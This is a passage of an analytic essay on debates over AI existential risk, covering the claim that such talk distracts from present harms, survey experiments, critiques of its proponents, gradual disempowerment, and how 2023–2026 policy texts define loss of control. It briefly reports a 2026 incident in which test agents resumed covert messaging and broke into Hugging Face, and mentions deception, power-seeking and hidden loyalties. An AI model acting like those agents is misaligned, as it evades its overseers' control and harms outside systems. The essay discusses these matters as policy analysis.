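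Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. For each effect the argument cites, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which DAIR was criticizing, so their reasons are worth checking.

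Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the money and the fear. That is plausible for 2023, but it overlooks that earlier warnings about superintelligence probably helped to start the race. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. But more investment in AI does not have to mean less attention to biased software, and some of the money could pay for work on that problem.

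The second effect is partly real, because executives have a lot of influence on AI policy. Swoboda and colleagues attribute this influence to the executives' money, and note that tobacco and energy executives gained similar influence while playing risks down. They add that a risk of extinction is an argument for strict laws. But politicians may hear that argument and still not pass them. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained that AI companies met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and got away with "toothless voluntary commitments".

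There is little evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues point out that when Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. But those images embarrassed Google in public, which poor pay for the people who label training data rarely does. A company could respond quickly to the first kind of harm and still prefer not to discuss the second. Their stronger example is that whistleblowers accused OpenAI in July 2024 of using illegal agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to distract the public with talk of catastrophe would be unlikely to silence the people best able to describe one.

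Laws offer the best test of the argument, and in California the result was the opposite of what it predicts. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. But counting laws by topic can mislead. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, points out that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labor but placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models. He adds that Britain set up a government institute focused on extreme risks while protections against workplace surveillance became increasingly inadequate.

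Politicians then became less interested in extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that they moved away from the subject at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. If extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention in Paris. Instead, France announced €109 billion of investment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had revoked Biden's order, including its duties for large models and its sections on civil rights. At least in this period, the desire for growth hindered work on present harms more than the fear of extinction did.

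The second premise is that attention is fixed, so any gain for one problem is a loss for another. Swoboda and colleagues cite search trends and funding figures which suggest that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while interest in extinction rose, though it might have grown faster without the competition. Parliaments do have limited time, and some measures help with only one problem. Removing racist text from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Other measures help with both. DAIR endorsed the Future of Life Institute's call for ways to mark and trace synthetic media, despite their other disagreements.

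Some countries may also get less attention than others. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither side of this debate adequately describes what AI could do to the global South. It cites Kenya, where misinformation campaigns did damage even before large language models arrived. Someone there might see little difference between a British minister who worries about extinction and one who worries about biased hiring software in London.

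### What alarming headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the distraction argument directly. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, all in the United States except 1,500 Britons in the second study. They assigned each participant either to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions about one of three topics, which were AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms, and its benefits. To keep the style consistent, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

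Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If the distraction argument held for ordinary readers, those who read about extinction would have worried less about problems such as bias and job losses. The table shows the effects of the headlines about existential risk.

| What people rated | Study | Change | Significant after adjustment? |
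|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | Yes |
| The same | 3 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | 3 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | No |
| The same | 3 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| The same | 3 | +0.11 | No |

The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect.

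Existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, also raised concern about immediate harms. The exception was the second study, where that concern fell by 0.42 points on the ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. The larger third study did not repeat this result, and its published figures imply that any fall was probably smaller than 0.2 points. The method also differed, as participants rated one statement of each kind in the second study and all of them in the third. The second result may have been chance, but it means that the paper's title sounds more certain than the data justify.

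In the third study, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They considered the two about equally significant if they happened.

These experiments are good evidence about how readers react to a few headlines, but the critics were mostly complaining about regulators, newspapers and money. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for only one bill has to choose. The experiments also don't include lobbyists or show what years of alarming coverage might do. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is about as much as the results support. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it concludes from the experiments that the claim of distraction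 "simply is not true".

People who fear extinction may have their own reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think that campaigns about extinction have not kept the public mobilized. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and do not see how the danger relates to their lives. Public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, warnings about extinction may not hold enough attention to displace other concerns, at least among the general public.

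### Are reckless people the real danger?

Some critics do not deny that AI could cause a catastrophe, but think that human failings would be the real cause. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and his co-authors imagine a government that connects AI to its nuclear weapons. They consider a disaster more likely if the AI is flawed and not very intelligent than if it is superintelligent. Swoboda and colleagues call this line of thought the argument from human frailty, which runs roughly as follows:

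1. AI poses an existential risk only where people are careless, ignorant or malicious.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing these failings.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

The last step is the weakest. Even if every disaster began with a human failing, people would need to know which failings to look for, and they might learn that only by studying the scenarios. OpenAI made a human error in July 2026 when it restarted its tests too soon, and its agents began exchanging messages again. But telling the engineers to be more careful would not have helped much unless they had also considered that agents might look for a new way to communicate.

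The first premise is true only if "frailty" covers almost everything. Suppose several laboratories publish results that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination, and nobody notices in time. A defender of the premise can call this a failure of foresight. But if any decision that leads to disaster counts as frailty, the premise means only that people could have acted differently, and it offers no guidance.

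People may also be unable to overcome their failings. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of modern AI, disagree so much about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. They infer that better habits may not be enough and that people may need more drastic protection. The disagreement is also a reason to be cautious about drastic measures, because the experts who design them could be the ones who are wrong.

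The argument from frailty is still useful for setting priorities. Most plausible AI disasters in the next few years probably involve someone who was in a hurry or meant harm. But the most likely cause of a disaster that kills millions need not be the most likely cause of one that kills everyone.

### Where the fear comes from and whom it serves

Other critics focus on the people who give the warnings. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that they think drives the pursuit of AGI. DAIR's *TESCREAL* expands it as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope that technology will free people from the limits of their biology, and several look forward to a vast civilization in space like the one in Bostrom's calculations. According to DAIR's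 *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which summarizes their paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which wanted to improve humanity through selective breeding. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of a machine meant to do everything.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It covers people who want opposite things. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The acronym therefore cannot explain why some of these people build AGI and others try to prevent it. It is better at identifying their shared belief that AGI would be one of the most important events in history. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky suggests that people can take this belief from someone who fears AGI and use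 it as a reason to build AGI.

Even if the history is right, it does not show that the risk is imaginary. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of the statistics that Hoes and Gilardi used, were eugenicists, but that does not invalidate significance tests. Whether a machine would resist correction depends on how it works. The origin of an idea matters more for judgments of value. If a community has long admired intelligence above other qualities, that is a reason to re-examine its claim that brilliant machines would be worthy successors to humanity.

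O'Sullivan is more concerned with power. He calls talk of superintelligence "politics masked as predictions" and notes that the people who predict it most vocally are building the systems they warn about. In his view, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that serves their interests because it requires huge investment, little regulation and control over the important decisions. Meanwhile, he argues, the public discusses machine consciousness instead of warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by algorithms.

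Another essay, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), questions the sincerity of the executives and researchers who signed a statement on extinction risk that year. It argues that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centers at once. The executives can answer that they fear later systems, or that a less careful rival would take their place. The second answer is convenient for anyone who profits from continuing, but the risk could be real even if the signatories were hypocrites.

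Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. A license that costs ten million dollars a year would be a small expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it would ruin a startup with five million. The suspicion was reasonable, since Altman proposed licenses for powerful models to the US Senate in May 2023. California's vetoed bill is weaker evidence of capture, because it would have applied only to models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train, which excluded startups, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The companies may still prefer weak rules they help write to strong rules written by others, which would also be capture. A company's general support for regulation therefore reveals less about its motives than its position on a specific bill and on who would inspect its systems.

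An AI executive who estimates the chance of disaster might exaggerate it to make his product seem powerful or understate it to avoid regulation. Outsiders can't tell which, so his estimate deserves less weight. But METR's records of the attack on Hugging Face would contain the same commands no matter who profited from publicizing them. O'Sullivan is right that there is no scientific consensus, but the fear isn't limited to people with something to sell. AI Impacts recruits its survey respondents from academic venues, and in both 2023 and 2024 the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

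### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the risk itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that, like electricity or the internet, can transform society without becoming a separate species. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they do not claim AI is unimportant.

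Their prediction relies on the difference between inventing something and using it. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, separate four stages: researchers develop a method, such as a language model; companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor; early users try it; and finally people and organizations adapt to it. Each stage has its own delays, so a model can do very well on tests long before it changes how a hospital works. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings around them.

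Narayanan and Kapoor propose making resilience "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Resilience means preparing for harm so that it does less damage and people recover faster, whatever caused it. A hospital with good backups, for example, can survive an attack by a criminal, a criminal with AI or an AI acting alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its main dangers would then resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. If a government let only three companies build advanced AI, it might have fewer systems to watch, but it would also make those companies extremely powerful.

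In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* returned to the thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that a single product had won them converts, because their argument does not depend on any one model. By the same logic, the success of GPT-6 Astra should not lose them any. That is consistent, but their prediction must still be testable. A fair test would be how quickly organizations let AI make important decisions, since they expect the delays there.

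In late 2025, they published a list of shared views with several people behind *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that if it arrived in the near future, the world would not be normal. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether and when such systems will exist.

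The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This is the same mistake the critics make, applied to the opposite view. People have motives for believing in a safe future as well as a dangerous one, but their motives aren't evidence of what will happen.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy overnight, but it offers less protection from accidents inside AI companies, such as the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the damage was a familiar kind of security breach, which Hugging Face contained by familiar means. That is true of this incident, but whether it remains true of future ones depends on how much more capable the agents in such tests become.

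### How present harms could add up

People do not have to choose between working on present harms and working on extinction risk if those harms can themselves grow into an existential catastrophe. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh explains how present harms could lead to existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, which involve a sudden catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative risks, which build up as smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock.

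Kasirzadeh's scenario, which doesn't require a superintelligence, combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each makes the others harder to deal with. After an attack on the power grid, for example, a government has to tell people where to find water and which roads are open. If deepfakes have led people to distrust every official message, more of them will die, and the government will have more trouble restoring order.

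*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process with no collapse at all. States, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI can do all the work, that need disappears, and so does much of people's influence. The process could unfold like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and those that refuse lose customers to those that don't.
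2. Less of a country's income goes to wages and more to the owners of AI, so the state gets most of its taxes from AI companies.
3. The government needs its citizens less and the companies more. A strike no longer costs it much, whereas a threat by the companies to move abroad does.
4. People get their news and advice from AI, and officials let it draft laws and budgets because it works faster. Citizens find it harder to notice what they are losing and to organize against it.
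5. Countries that try to slow down become poorer and militarily weaker than their rivals, so most of them give in.
6. Food, electricity and defense come to depend on systems that nobody understands well enough to replace. People can no longer reverse any of the earlier steps.

A government might not notice the second step as a problem. Suppose a country earns 100 units a year, 60 in wages taxed at 30% and 40 in profits taxed at 20%. The state collects 18 from wages and 8 from profits. AI then triples total income to 300 but halves wages to 30, leaving 270 in profits. The state now collects 9 from wages and 54 from profits. Its revenue has more than doubled, but workers now earn half as much and supply only a seventh of that revenue.

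Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue. Their rulers can pay for police and palaces without taxing many people, and they often give citizens little say. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it remained one. Income that does not depend on citizens may therefore do much less damage where strong institutions already exist.

The first two steps are also uncertain. Earlier machines replaced some workers but made others more productive, and wages eventually rose. This could happen again if people remain better than AI at enough of the work. The scenario requires AI that can do nearly everything people are paid for, so it depends on AGI almost as much as the takeover scenario does. However, it does not require the AI to seek power.

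The main objection to both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit is that societies may correct themselves along the way. Industrialization brought child labor and filthy cities, and over the following century people won factory laws, sewers and the vote. Voters who lose their jobs to AI will be angry long before the sixth step, and politicians who want to stay in office will have to respond. Small harms also do not necessarily add up, since a minor cyberattack may lead a country to protect its power grid before a major attack.

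This objection is strong for the early steps, when people can still strike and their votes still count. It becomes weaker later, because past reforms depended on power that people would be losing. Employers in the nineteenth century gave in to strikes because nobody else could run their factories. Speed also matters, because a change that once took a century could take a decade or two with AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to show that people would lose their influence faster than they would react, and they have made this plausible without showing that it is likely.

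Even if present harms can grow into an existential catastrophe, work on them covers only part of the danger. Testing for racial bias, for example, would not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. Safety measures such as a better-isolated test environment also leave some present harms unaddressed, such as an artist not being paid for her pictures. The two kinds of work overlap most where the harm is a loss of bargaining power. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and a government could similarly give its citizens a share in the profits of AI. This would help people who lose their jobs soon and leave the whole population less dependent on the goodwill of a few companies later. It would be easiest to introduce while the state still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

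## How policy documents state the risk

Politicians and executives seldom argue about the premises of an intelligence explosion or the value of future lives. Their declarations, laws and open letters describe the danger in a few words, such as "extinction", "loss of control" or "systemic risk", and the choice of words limits what they have promised. For example, a government's promise to prevent extinction doesn't cover an AI that rules people without killing them. The wording can also be vague, as when a company promises that its models will work "as intended" without specifying whose intentions it means.

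### Extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The sentence is short enough that people who disagree about most other things can sign it. Signers can think extinction is as bad as eight billion deaths, or care mainly about Bostrom's 10²³ future lives. They don't have to agree on how likely the disaster is or how it would happen. But a government could accept the sentence and still not know how much to spend or whether to allow the next model.

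The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests familiar remedies, such as inspectors and international agencies. It also obscures the fact that AI, unlike a pandemic, is a commercial product, and several of the signatories were selling early versions of the technology they warned about. As the previous section described, critics asked why these executives did not stop. A milder criticism is that signing committed them to nothing. That same month, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law, though he withdrew the threat within days. This does not prove him insincere, since he may have wanted strict rules of a different kind, but he could sign the statement without saying which rules he would accept.

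The statement also covers only extinction, so it leaves out permanent AI rule over people who survive.

### Loss of control

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The countries saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

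"Issues of control" is a mild phrase for a machine that people cannot stop. The wording let governments that disagreed about superintelligence sign the same text, and it presented control as one problem among several, alongside cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation. The countries agreed to study the risks together and meet again, but they set no limit on what anyone could build.

Later summits moved away from even this. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, contrasts Bletchley's focus on safety with the New Delhi Declaration of 2026, which emphasizes "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The declaration still mentions the security of AI systems, but a country could satisfy it by encouraging companies to regulate themselves.

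The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The 2026 edition defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It lists this under malfunctions, separately from malicious use and systemic effects such as those on jobs. The definition doesn't specify what happens to people afterwards, so it covers both a loss of control that leads to human extinction and one that does people little harm.

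Bengio and his colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for such a scenario but were improving in relevant ones, such as working for a long time without supervision. They report that experts' views on its likelihood range from implausible to likely. Experts disagree about which abilities future systems will have, whether those systems would use them against people, and how much freedom people will give them. These disagreements are roughly over the premises of the argument about superintelligence, and the report does not resolve them.

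The International AI Safety Report describes a dilemma for governments but recommends no particular policy. Governments may waste money or block useful technology if they act on weak evidence, and may be unprepared if they wait for strong evidence. A minister can use the report to justify acting early or waiting, depending on which mistake she fears more.

The edition appeared in February 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident would not count as a loss of control under its definition, because people could still shut the agents out. A definition that requires control to be lost permanently describes the catastrophe well but works badly as a warning, because nobody can respond by the time it is met.

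### Systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the strictest of these texts. It uses the term "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition would include human extinction, although it doesn't mention it.

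The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act mentions loss of control in recital 110, not in its legal definition of systemic risk. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, and they help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves. Recital 110 repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" and adds the possibility that models could copy themselves or train other models.

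The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply, gives the subject much more prominence. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-improvement and power-seeking.

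The word "reliably" makes this definition more useful than the one in Bengio's report. In July 2026, people could shut down OpenAI's agents but had not reliably directed them. A regulator who applies the code can therefore treat such an incident as evidence of the risk while there is still time to respond.

The code also requires each company to propose in advance which levels of risk it will accept, and to go ahead only if a model stays within them. Two companies could both comply even if one accepted a 1% chance of losing control and the other 0.001%, unless the Commission objected. Signing is voluntary, since companies may show in other ways that they obey the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

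The Act does not apply to military AI, and its duties depend on companies placing models on the European market. It may therefore not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with most of the agents in July. The Act also ties what it calls systemic risk to individual large models, but the accumulative risk that Kasirzadeh describes need not involve any model above the threshold.

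### Pace

In 2026, much of the debate was about the speed of AI development. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on September 12. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

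Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to accept evaluators as well, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Three days after the essay, Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety concerns.

People who argue about the pace of AI development have usually accepted superintelligence as the goal. The word "pace" fits Bostrom's timing model, but it leaves little room for the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, or for people who do not want superintelligence even if it is safe. It can also make a company look more cautious than it is, because the company can say it is pacing itself whether it has stopped a training run or only postponed a launch by a week.

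The commitment depends on what would make a company slow down. Altman gave one answer on September 29, the day after OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model" and that OpenAI needs "very confident safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. His stated reason was that people should not "have a bunch of anxiety". A safety case could relieve the public's anxiety without being correct, so it ought to be judged by whether independent experts can find a mistake in it.

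In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to a threshold. According to Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026), he wants laboratories to agree on common limits that depend on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models. This is the right condition for progress, since people cannot correct what they do not understand. But researchers understand little of how large models work inside, so the limits would either stop the industry now or require only a modest kind of understanding. Somebody would have to decide how much understanding is enough.

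Zuckerberg would instead limit how laboratories use computing power. In ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Meta's AI chief says Zuckerberg has called on all laboratories to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people rather than to self-improvement. Outsiders could check such a rule more easily than a claim about understanding. But the rule would still let the total computing power used for self-improvement grow. If a company cuts the share it uses for self-improvement from half to 10% while its total grows from 100 units to 1,000, the amount used for self-improvement doubles from 50 units to 100.

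Companies that agree with competitors to hold back their products may also be breaking antitrust law. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A law limiting the pace of development would largely solve this, since companies could obey it without making an agreement among themselves. Executives who want to slow down together therefore have a reason to ask for legislation.

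Amodei repeated his commitment on November 19, in a speech on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Expansión reports that he promised to adjust training and releases to the state of safety and human control, and to keep to the company's principles under commercial and political pressure. Although this is still only a promise, it matters more now that the company is listed, because more people might want him to break it.

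### National advantage

The US government has mostly described the danger as losing to China. The main title of its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is "Winning the Race". In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation" with burdensome rules, but conceded that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The order (Federal Register, 2026) presents the same cybersecurity effort as serving both security and "our global AI dominance".

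Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages AI companies to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. Early access helps a power company fix its software before criminals get the model. It would do little against a model that escaped during training, long before release.

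By September, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, other companies had disclosed incidents of their own, and Amodei had published his essay. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, which quotes most of the text, each company promises four layers of oversight:

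1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

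The last three layers could catch a company that neglects its own rules. But they all check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the accord does not specify what the controls must achieve. If a company designed its controls to stop half of all dangerous behavior and they did, an auditor could confirm that the system worked. The standard also assumes that the developer's intentions are good, so a model with a hidden loyalty to its owner, like those Davidson and his co-authors worry about, would meet it.

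Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The four layers also do not include a point at which a company must stop training. When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law.

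Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Rugaber and colleagues also quote Alex Pascal, who directs a research center on the internet and society and thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race can reduce the danger. He is right that the accord does not end the race, because a company could follow all four steps and still train its next model as fast as it could.

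The accord still has some value. According to iDNES.cz's December report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promise to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. The committee reviewing compliance is due to meet by January 31, 2027. Anyone can check whether the companies and the committee meet these deadlines. If they do, later laws can rely on auditors who already know the systems. Crowell & Moring note that Illinois already requires safety audits, that California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, with many of the same elements.

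Trump described the aim differently on the day he signed, saying that he would "never stifle" AI, that America was "leading by a lot" and that there was no "second place" in the contest with China. This view leaves out the possibility that both countries lose because neither can control the AI it has built. And if America really is far ahead, it can more easily give up some of its lead to work on safety, as Bostrom suggested a leading company might.

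The same priority shaped the next body Trump created, the "Super Intelligence Force", which he announced on October 4. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members will include the vice president and the treasury secretary. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". According to Crowell & Moring, it must also consult consumers, religious organizations and others, and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. The report could still take the risks seriously, but the group's stated purpose favors rejecting any proposal that would make America lose its lead.

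### The dialogue with China

The US government uses stronger language about control when it talks to the Chinese government. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, their governments announced a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expect to compare ways of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They will also set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

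Here two rivals share a danger, a fact that the image of a race leaves out. The dialogue also requires little trust, since neither side has to give up any technology. Bessent was careful not to promise more than dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned both countries to have no illusions about their differences. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump said of cooperation, "Why would I want to do anything?"

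The warning channel depends on domestic reporting, because a government can warn another only about incidents it has heard of. Under the White House accord, however, teams and auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Some American states require companies to report critical incidents, but without a similar national duty, Washington might learn of an escape from the newspapers, at the same time as Beijing.

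### What the American government now calls AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, praises the technology's "limitless opportunities" and mentions no danger.

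Under the order, agencies must not even "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms where it applies. For now, "Super Intelligence" still means whatever American law calls artificial intelligence, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. A program that recommends films therefore qualifies. Croxton (2026) explains in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump took over an existing term of art. In Bostrom's sense of the term, no superintelligence exists yet, and the central question is whether anyone should build one. That question no longer arises under the order's definition, which covers systems the country has had for decades.

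Trump's use of "super intelligence" as a new word for AI has already caused confusion. When Meta's Alexandr Wang warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, the Common Dreams article *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that he did not mean Trump's term. The new word also affects diplomacy. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to use it. A few days before the summit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had used the ordinary term. An agreement to manage the risks of "super intelligence" could now concern either machines that might escape human control or all AI, including spam filters.

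The order told Trump's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, by November 28. The new definition could undo some of the damage if it reserves the term for systems far beyond human ability. A bad definition could make it almost impossible to write a law about superintelligence without covering all of AI.

In late November, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) notes that a binding rule could violate companies' freedom of speech. The public does not seem enthusiastic. In a poll mentioned by Crowell & Moring, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve AI's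 reputation. The change might backfire, because people who look up the term will find thirty years of warnings about superintelligence.

### Prohibition

Wang, who leads work on building superintelligence at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted a warning about it on November 22. He wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. In Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he also criticizes the "lazy thinking" of colleagues who believe superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely.

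Wang argued that AI will soon automate AI research because the work is far less demanding than proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers from 1859. An Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model had announced a proof two days earlier, and independent mathematicians reportedly consider it almost certainly valid. If the proof holds, raw reasoning is no longer the obstacle to automating AI research. But that research also depends on experiments, which Wang lists among the remaining gaps.

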